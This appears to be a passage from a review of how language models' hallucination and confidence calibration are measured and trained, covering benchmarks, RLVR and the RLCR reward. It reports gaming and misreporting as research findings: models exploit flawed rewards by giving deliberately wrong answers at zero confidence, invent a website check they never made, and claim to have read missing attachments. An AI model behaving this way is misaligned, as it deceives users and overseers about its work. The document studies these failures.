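The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so the error rates of two leading models can be worked out from their published figures. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% incorrectly. Those errors are about 69% of the 32% it did not get right, and this share is its hallucination rate. It resembles the invented model A, with the highest accuracy on the list and a high hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest.

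Which of the two models ranks higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Carbon leads by 8 points when the test deducts one point per wrong answer. With a penalty of about half a point, the two would tie, and with a smaller one Fable would lead. Jackson and colleagues suggest half a point as a possible penalty for a later version. By the threshold formula, that penalty suits a user who wants an answer whenever it has at least a one-in-three chance of being right.

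Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but is not in the top three by net score, so its score is at most 46 and its accuracy is below about 49%. It gives few wrong answers partly because it leaves about half of the questions without a full answer. Even a very small model can get a very low hallucination rate this way. In an older copy of the standings, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

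News reports have mixed up these measures. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, apparently because it has the highest net score. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a figure for Carbon that is probably Argon's and treats it as a share of all factual questions.

Net scores on version 1.1 can be compared across models because every model gets the same questions. Comparisons with the earlier version are less reliable because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The leading score still rose from 4.8 to 54 in a year, and since the newer set is harder, that rise probably understates the improvement. Artificial Analysis has made part of the set public, but there is little sign that models have simply learned those questions.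 Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

### The calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

A model that answers a question on AA-Omniscience gets the same grade whether it is 55% or 99% sure. Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert-level questions mentioned earlier, gives no credit for abstaining, but testers ask each model to state a confidence from 0% to 100% along with its answer. They then report a calibration error next to the accuracy. It resembles the expected calibration error (ECE), except that it squares the gap between accuracy and confidence in each group of answers before averaging, and takes the square root at the end:

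RMS calibration error = √( Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ))² )

RMS stands for root mean square, and the squaring gives large gaps more weight. The earlier example of a model that gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, with six right in each group, has an ECE of 0.15 but an RMS calibration error of √(½ × 0.3²), or about 0.21. Anyone comparing calibration errors from different papers therefore has to check which formula each paper used. The values that Wang and colleagues found on this exam, for instance, are ECEs.

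Question selection also affects the calibration error. The exam's makers discarded questions that the leading models of the time could already answer, so accuracy started out very low. If a model is right 10% of the time and states 90% confidence on every answer, its calibration error is 0.8. If its successor is right 50% of the time and still states 90%, the error falls to 0.4, although the newer model is no better at telling what it knows. A falling calibration error on this exam may therefore reflect more knowledge and no change in how the model states its confidence. Comparing these errors can reveal differences in calibration only when the models have similar accuracy, and even then it does not measure discrimination.

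The exam now also has several editions. Artificial Analysis runs both the original, with 2,500 questions, and HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 split equally between knowledge and reasoning. A calibration error measured on one doesn't apply to the other.

Models also state high confidence outside exam questions. In a study by Lenz, five frontier models judged 997 factual claims and rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of the answers. For claims whose verdict fell between plainly true and plainly false, all five agreed only about one time in ten. When models disagree on a claim, at most one verdict can be right, so some of that confidence was probably misplaced. Agreement rates don't measure how much, because measuring calibration requires knowing the right answers.

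### What developers test

Developers also test their models on material that outsiders cannot see, such as conversations in which a user flagged a factual error. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, which collects companies' claims about AI, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on such conversations than its predecessor. OpenAI also reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on prompts about medicine, law and finance, where errors can be especially harmful.

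These conversations are closer to real use than exam questions are, but they are not a representative sample, because each one was included after a user noticed a model's mistake. The set leaves out conversations in which nothing went wrong, so its error rate will be higher than in normal traffic. It also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, such as false statements that sound plausible to someone who doesn't know the subject. The selection may also make new models look better than they are. If the flagged replies came mostly from a new model's predecessor, the set contains the questions on which the predecessor was weakest, and a new model that makes just as many mistakes, but on different questions, would score better on it.

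Readers also can't tell from a relative reduction what share of claims is still inaccurate. A 37.3% reduction could take that share from 40% to 25%, or from 4% to 2.5%. It can't be compared with another company's percentage reduction either, because the conversations, baseline and graders are all different.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether the model responds safely to harmful requests. OpenAI built those tests around cases that its existing models were handling poorly, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. The same warning applies to a factual test that starts from users' complaints.

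How two of Google's models rank against each other depends on the test. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports Google's claim that Gemini 4 Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal tests. On AA-Omniscience, Carbon did worse, with a hallucination rate of 11% against Argon's 4%. Carbon's wrong answers also appear to make up a larger share of all questions, so the difference in denominators doesn't explain the reversal. Both results can be true, because AA-Omniscience asks for short facts from memory, while Google says that Carbon retrieved relevant sources and pointed out discrepancies to the user before acting. A model may guess more than another when it has no sources, yet stay closer to them when it does.

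Anthropic tests its Claude models on factual questions and on flawed requests. In a missing-input test, the user might ask for a summary of an attached report when there is no attachment. A false-premise test puts an untrue assumption into the question, for example by asking how long a bridge was closed after a fire that never happened. In both cases, the model should point out what is missing or untrue rather than just abstain. Replying "I don't know how long it was closed" would leave the user believing in the fire. AbstentionBench, discussed in the next section, includes false premises among other kinds of unanswerable question.

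Such tests measure how models handle defective requests, which are rare. Suppose that one request in a hundred refers to a missing attachment, and that a model invents the contents 10% of the time. The test would show a failure rate of 10%, but a user would meet the problem once in a thousand requests. A test made up only of defective requests would also give full marks to a model that objects to everything, so it needs to include sound requests and penalize needless objections. A model that says it has read a missing attachment has also made a false work report, which separate tests of agents cover, as described below.

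### Errors in ordinary use

Measuring the error rate in ordinary use would require a random sample of the questions people ask, answered by the product they use with its search tools on. One study came closer to testing the product people use than to sampling their questions at random. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the company Oumi, working for the New York Times, ran 4,326 Google searches and checked the AI-written summaries above the results. The summaries were correct 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3.

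The questions came from SimpleQA, which kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Google objected that the questions contain mistakes and don't reflect what people search for. Selecting hard questions raises the error rate, so 9% may overstate the rate for everyday searches. Oumi also used a language model to check the answers, and that model can be wrong.

The linked pages did not fully support 37% of Gemini 2's correct answers and 56% of Gemini 3's. A link makes an answer look checked, so many of these correct answers were unverified claims in the sense used here. A test that grades only the answer would count them all as successes.

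One-off tests also miss whether a chatbot gives the same answer from one day to the next. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, studied this in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of its 2026 benchmark. Fact checkers put the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on contested public questions. The questions ranged from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

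Full Fact calls the results mixed. The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive ones. But several presented outdated figures as current or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and gives examples. England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but several models gave that year on some days and 2022 on others. In mid-September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

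One of Gemini's errors came from a calculation. On 4 August, to work out how many migrants had reached the country in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the 14,526 arrivals up to 1 August. The arithmetic was right, but the result, 12,210, still included the arrivals on 1 August. A reader who saw only that number would have had no reason to suspect that Gemini had calculated it rather than found it in the official statistics.

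The changes from day to day resemble the disagreement among repeated samples that researchers use as a measure of a model's uncertainty. But a changed answer does not prove that the model was unsure on either day, because a chatbot that searches the web may find a different page, or a developer may update the model overnight. Either way, a user who asks once has no sign that the answer would have been different the day before. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, says that answers came in the same confident tone whether they were correct or out of date.

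Twenty-two questions, all about British life, are too few to yield an error rate, and asking each one seventy times does not broaden the range of subjects. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in five months, some of which the models corrected days later. This count cannot be turned into a rate or compared with the percentages above without the number of answers that the fact checkers examined. But the trial, like the daily questions, provides evidence that benchmarks without repetition cannot, because it followed individual errors over time and found that some persisted.

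## Does training for reasoning make models more overconfident?

The tests above score finished models, so they cannot show which stage of training made a model overconfident. RLVR is a plausible cause because its reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on how the model reached it or how sure it sounded. Studies that follow a model through RLVR, or that ask it unanswerable questions, mostly find harm, but studies that compare reasoning models with ordinary chat models mostly find that the reasoning models state their confidence more accurately.

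### How rewarding right answers raises confidence

A widely used RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative.

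Suppose the answer to a competition problem is 204, and the model gets it in four of ten attempts. The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right attempt gets a normalized reward of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. After one update the model gives 204 slightly more often, and after many it may give 204 nearly every time. Its repeated samples agree more often, and it assigns a higher probability to the answer's tokens.

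The model's higher confidence on this problem is justified. But one of the four correct attempts may have derived 204 while another made an unjustified assumption and reached it by luck, and both get +1.22. Problems that are too hard for the model don't lower its confidence. If all ten attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so GRPO changes nothing, even if the model was certain each time.

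Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that overconfidence follows from the structure of this objective. The expected reward on a problem is the total probability of right responses. A model can therefore score just as well by dividing its probability among several right responses, so they overstate when they conclude that, unless training also rewards variety, any optimal model puts all its probability on one response. But if the problem has only one right final answer, every optimal model gives that answer with certainty. They also argue that the model stays nearly certain on similar new problems, because a network's output changes gradually between similar inputs, even though the right answer can change abruptly.

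In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show that dividing by σ can introduce a separate bias when the reward is a score for the stated probability of an event with a random outcome. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, the model's forecasts cluster around 80%, and the reward is based on the Brier score. Raising the forecast slightly improves the score if the event happens and lowers it by four times as much if it doesn't. Since the event is four times as likely to happen as not, the two effects cancel on average. Dividing by σ makes the gain and the loss equal in size, so the more frequent gain outweighs the loss and the forecast drifts towards 100%. Without the division, Bereket and Leskovec's models stayed calibrated. *AlphaBet* (2026), which also trains forecasting models without the division, adds that the distortion can instead make forecasts less extreme,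 depending on how widely the scores vary for each outcome.

### Confidence before and after RLVR

Ma and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, an open model. They switched off its built-in reasoning mode, trained it with GRPO on competition mathematics, and tested it on the 2024 AIME problems, with eight samples per problem. Its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. By the end of training, it was almost equally confident in all its answers, although it solved only about 42% of the problems.

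They also report averages over five mathematics tests. Positive calibration error (PCE) is a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Confidence measure | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
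| Stated confidence | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The ECE fell for both token probabilities and stated confidence, because accuracy rose by 11 points and closed part of the gap between accuracy and confidence. The PCE rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence, so the claim that RLVR increased overconfidence holds only for token probabilities. Discrimination worsened for both measures. After training, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, as one would expect if a model gives nearly every answer the same confidence.

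The rise in confidence to 0.98 and the calibration errors probably come from different measures of confidence. The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. With confidence above 0.98 and accuracy around 42%, the ECE should be at least 0.55, but Ma and colleagues report 0.370 for token probabilities and 0.515 for stated confidence on AIME24. Their PCE is also sometimes larger than their ECE, which their formula rules out, so they may have averaged it over the overconfident answers alone. Confidence clearly rose, but the effect on calibration is less certain than it appears from the headline figures.

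Some of the weakness in stated confidence also predates RLVR. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that a model's stated confidence values already clustered on a few numbers before this training, and that GRPO did not spread them out.

### Questions that have no answer

Unanswerable questions test overconfidence without requiring a model to state its confidence, since no definite answer is justified. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench*. Some have no known answer, and others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or recent events, or leave out a necessary detail. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers also made unanswerable versions of standard mathematics and science problems by deleting everything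 before the final question.

The main score is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Asking for the missing detail or pointing out the false premise counts as abstaining. A small language model judges the replies, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were trained from: a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science, where s1.1 was more accurate than Qwen on answerable questions. When a question lacked a necessary detail, the reasoning models often invented it and solved the resulting problem. Their chains of thought expressed more doubt than their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err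 Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain.

These two models learned to reason from examples of other models' reasoning, so the 24% drop does not isolate the effect of RLVR. Tülu 3, an open model family, provides more direct evidence because its developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. For most kinds of question, abstention improved during training on example replies and then on human preferences, but declined after RLVR. For questions with missing context, however, the sharp drop came during training on example replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that those examples rarely included such questions. A model can therefore learn to answer when it should abstain before any training that rewards only correctness.

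Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward based only on correctness. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. After training, the other three models refused 1% of the time or less.

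Shi, Zhao and Song describe this as a reduction of more than 80% in some cases, but the starting refusal rates were low, averaging between 0% and 20% across their tests of unanswerable questions. Their scoring is also strict. A reply counts as a refusal only if its final answer is exactly "I don't know", so a model that explains what is missing and then gives a conditional answer gets no credit.

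Their second experiment is better evidence of why refusals fell. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing those. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on the word problems rose to 81%, compared with 1% after standard training. Accuracy on answerable mathematics mostly fell by 5 points or less, though it fell by up to 10 on one set of 40 problems. The smallest model hardly changed until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Both experiments used the same algorithm, so the loss of refusals came from which responses were rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

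After the modified training, Qwen2.5-7B also refused 94% of unanswerable factual questions, which suggests that the effect carried over to facts. But Shi, Zhao and Song tested no answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to refuse everything except ordinary mathematics would have scored just as well.

### More claims, right and wrong

In an earlier and much-discussed result, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) reported that o3 had a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. Each model's accuracy and hallucination rate add up to less than 100%, and the last column assumes that the remainder is abstentions.

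| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

All three are reasoning models, so the comparison can't show what reasoning training does to a model without it. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong, and said more research was needed to find the cause. It expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. If the rates are shares of all questions, about 36% of the answers o3 gave were wrong, compared with 25% for o1. Under the scoring rule discussed earlier, o3 still scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 points, and o1 scores higher if it is more. On SimpleQA the two were closer, with hallucination rates of 51% for o3 and 44% for o1.

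### Evidence that reasoning improves stated confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with instruction-tuned models from the same families. Each model worked through a question, assessed its confidence, and chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The questions came from two factual trivia datasets and four sets of multiple-choice academic problems. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The three exceptions were all in AUROC.

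Higher accuracy does not explain the result. On NonambigQA, one of the trivia sets, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its counterpart but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). The preprint's tables give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode on every dataset, apparently in error. This leaves up to six of the 36 comparisons in doubt, but the others show the same pattern.

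Yoon and colleagues also examined which parts of the reasoning made the difference. They took chains of thought by R1-Distill-Qwen, a distilled reasoning model, had GPT-4.1 remove particular elements, and asked the distilled model for its answer and confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA, the other trivia set, where accuracy stayed between 70% and 73%.

| Chain of thought | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
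|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Keeping only the steps that supported the answer made the expected calibration error (ECE) slightly worse than having no chain of thought. The model apparently bases its confidence partly on how the argument reads, and an argument without false starts reads as more certain. Removing the hedging phrases also raised confidence, but the model was still more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Instruction-tuned models also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of this exploratory style. For example, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

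A broader comparison, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found a similar pattern. Stated confidence correlated more strongly with the chance of being right in reasoning models than in non-reasoning models. Reasoning models also used finer gradations, giving a multiple of 5% in 61.1% of their reports, compared with 91.4% for non-reasoning models. Overconfidence remained common, with stated confidence averaging 88% across all models and question sets.

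However, doubt in a chain of thought is not always informative. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analyzed 15,282 chains from 15 models and found that training for reasoning made models acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgments were often unrelated, or negatively related, to whether the answer was right.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Yoon and colleagues cut chains of thought off at successive points and found that the calibration of reasoning models improved steadily as they used more of the chain. Instruction-tuned models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best with no reasoning. But when the researchers added the word "Wait" to make reasoning models continue past the point where they would have stopped, calibration did not reliably improve further.

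Several other studies found that more reasoning did harm, though they measured different things. Kirichenko and colleagues interrupted s1.1's reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more tokens, the model was more accurate on answerable problems, but it abstained about as often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. Results for o1 were mixed. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning led models to attempt more factual questions and hallucinate more. In one example, gpt-oss-20b was unsure at first, then recalled or made up details that supported its initial guess, and finally gave a wrong answer with confidence.

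*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every reasoning setting. From the low to the high setting, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero by construction, so ECE equals average confidence, and the increase shows that the models became more confident in their wrong answers. The analysis excludes questions they got right, where a similar rise in confidence would have improved calibration.

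*Don't Think Twice!* (2025) gives the largest figures, but for a different task. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to predict how much confidence experts had assigned to scientific statements, such as those in UN climate panel reports. It overstated the experts' confidence by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. A model could make this error about other people's certainty and still judge its own answers well.

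*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that calibration is worst when the chain of thought is of moderate length. It suggests that a short chain catches mistakes and improves calibration, a moderate one leads the model to settle on a hypothesis before testing it, and a long one sometimes lets the model abandon that hypothesis. This would explain why studies covering different ranges of length disagree, but it does not fit the steady improvement that Yoon and colleagues saw.

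### Why the findings differ

The choice of baseline accounts for much of the conflict. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models, whose calibration had already been damaged by ordinary post-training, as OpenAI's finding about GPT-4 suggests. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for example, gave more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers one of the top two confidence levels. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than an instruction-tuned model and still be less well calibrated than it was before RLVR.

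OR1-Preview is R1-Distill-Qwen with further reinforcement learning, so comparing the two in Yoon and colleagues' data comes close to a before-and-after test. OR1-Preview's ECE was slightly worse on both trivia sets (0.052 against 0.042, and 0.219 against 0.195), but its AUROC was slightly better (0.795 against 0.782, and 0.759 against 0.749). These differences are too small to support either side.

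Stating a confidence level and deciding whether to answer are also different tasks. R1-Distill-Qwen spread its stated confidence over more levels than its counterpart but rarely went below 55%. Such a model can rank its answers sensibly and still almost never abstain, so its good scores for stated confidence are compatible with the failures on AbstentionBench. In the experiments described earlier, Wang and colleagues also found that models seldom act on the confidence they state.

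The results for mathematics are harder to reconcile. After GRPO, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.532, while the reasoning models in Yoon and colleagues' study scored between 0.776 and 0.871 on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro. Those models were four times as large, reasoned at length and answered multiple-choice questions, whereas Qwen3-8B was tested on competition problems with its reasoning mode off. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with size, so size may explain part of the gap, but neither study varied these conditions one at a time.

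RLVR may raise a model's confidence, while the reasoning the model writes before each answer brings that confidence closer to its accuracy. Ma and colleagues' experiment supports the first effect when confidence is measured by token probabilities. The experiment with shortened chains supports the second, since it changed only the text and not the model's parameters. Outsiders can rarely test a leading model both before and after RLVR, so it is unknown which effect is larger in today's leading models.

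## How can a reward make stated confidence match accuracy?

A reward based only on correctness is the same for a right answer given with 55% confidence as for one given with 99%, so RLVR with this reward does not train a model to distinguish the two. Several groups have therefore made models state a confidence with each answer and included it in the reward. If the reward depended only on how well confidence matched accuracy, a model could earn full reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

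### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a formula that removes this temptation. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

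R = c − (q − c)²

The first term is the correctness-only reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score for that one answer. At full confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. At zero confidence, both get 0.

Suppose the model's answer has probability p of being right. The reward is then 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected reward is

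E = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The part in square brackets is the expected Brier score, which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as shown earlier. Substituting this gives

E = p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. An honest report therefore earns the highest expected reward, p². Since p² rises with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, the expected rewards for reporting them honestly are 0.36 and 0.09.

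The training program has no access to p, only to whether each attempt was right, so a lucky guess at 99% confidence receives almost the full point. The formula describes the average reward over many attempts at questions the model can't distinguish by difficulty, and training has to run long enough for the results to average out.

RLCR also rewards a model less for improving on questions it usually gets wrong than on questions it usually gets right. For an honest model, raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under RLVR, which rewards only correctness, both improvements add 0.1.

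### Rules that pay for wrong answers

Both terms of the formula are necessary. With the Brier term alone, an honest report earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is either 1 or 0. A model can rarely be sure that an answer is right, but it can always earn the maximum by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues applied this reward to the whole output of a model they had already trained with RLVR. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy fell to zero.

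Adding a point for correctness solves the problem for the Brier score, but not for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic rule gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and it too makes honesty the best policy for any fixed answer. With the point for correctness added, an honest report earns

E = p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) = p − H(p)

Here H(p) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.693 at p = 0.5.

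If an answer has an even chance of being right and the model honestly states 50% confidence, RLCR gives a reward of 0.75 if the answer is right and −0.25 if it is wrong, an average of 0.25. The logarithmic rule gives 0.307 or −0.693, an average of −0.193. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, also stated honestly, RLCR gives 0.96 or −0.64, and the logarithmic rule gives 0.777 or −1.609. The table shows the averages, along with those for exaggerated reports.

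| Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Expected reward, RLCR | Expected reward, correctness plus logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 99% | 0.60 | −0.13 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.01 | −1.81 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Under RLCR, an honest attempt always earns more reward than a deliberately wrong answer. Under the logarithmic rule, the wrong answer in the last row earns more than an honest attempt with an even chance of being correct. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a break-even chance of about 0.648, below which a model earns more by deliberately answering wrong.

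The trouble comes from right answers given at low confidence. The logarithmic rule has no lower limit, so a right answer stated at 1% loses 4.6 points, more than the one point it earns for being correct. The Brier penalty for a right answer is never more than 1. Damani and colleagues prove more generally that a model keeps its incentive to answer correctly only if, at every confidence, the penalty on a right answer exceeds the penalty on a wrong one by no more than the reward for correctness. Any bounded rule meets this condition if the reward for correctness is large enough. One point is too small if the Brier penalty counts double, because an honest report then earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half.

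Damani and colleagues demonstrated the failure with a guessing game. They showed a model up to five random draws from a hidden distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next, or to reply −1 with a confidence of 0 if it was really unsure. A model trained with the logarithmic version replied −1 nearly every time. The RLCR model guessed right 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. On real questions the difference was much smaller. The model trained with the logarithmic version was 2.6 points less accurate than the RLCR model and had an ECE of 0.07 instead of 0.03, but it did not collapse.

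### What RLCR achieved

For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters. They used GRPO but left out the division by the standard deviation, a step that can distort forecasts. One set of 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from two paragraphs mixed with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often could not know the answer.

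They tested the resulting models on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and mathematics. In the third row, the confidence comes from a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on six other sets | AUROC | ECE |
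|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The RLVR model's ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate, as happens when a model gives 100% confidence for every answer. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03, and the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.9 points, well within the margin of error of about 3 points.

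The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLVR, because its model was not trained to state a confidence. The testers added a sentence to the end of its output asking for one. But giving it the full RLCR prompt, including the analysis of uncertainty, reduced its ECE only to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09 and its replies became less than half as long. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, not the additional reasoning.

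ECE varied widely across the other six sets, around an average of 0.21. It was 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.34 on SimpleQA, where the model answered 12% of the questions correctly. On CommonsenseQA, the RLCR model got 91% right but had an ECE of 0.30, much worse than the RLVR model's 0.09. Overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong answers, here 9%, so the RLCR model must have been badly underconfident. It may have kept stating the middling confidence that suited its training questions. The RLVR model stated near-certainty as usual, which looks like good calibration on a test this easy.

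RLCR can make a model less confident in a wrong answer without stopping it from inventing evidence. Asked in SimpleQA who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018, the RLVR model named the wrong person with 100% confidence. The RLCR model gave a different wrong name with 25% confidence, which is more useful. But its analysis also stated that the awarding society's website had no information about the winner, although the model had not looked at any website. The reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence, so it does not discourage the model from inventing a check in its analysis.

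Training on 15,000 mathematics problems produced a similar result, but with clearer drawbacks. On mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). The separate classifier matched RLCR on ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). On other subjects, RLCR had a lower ECE than RLVR (0.25 against 0.49) but was 1.6 points less accurate.

In another version, Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 examples of more specific uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy outside mathematics dropped to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then entered an unrelated number as its final answer. Warning against this in the prompt brought accuracy back up to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from formatting errors rather than lost knowledge.

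The benefit also varies by model. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.38 with RLVR and 0.09 with RLCR, while Qwen3-8B improved less, from 0.36 to 0.23.

### Rewarding only the confidence

The logarithmic rule is safe if the model cannot change its answer to improve its score. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) uses the rule this way. During training, the model first answers a question. With that answer fixed, it then states a confidence from 0 to 10, and only the tokens of that number earn a reward or affect the update. The reward is the logarithmic score, with no added point for a correct answer.

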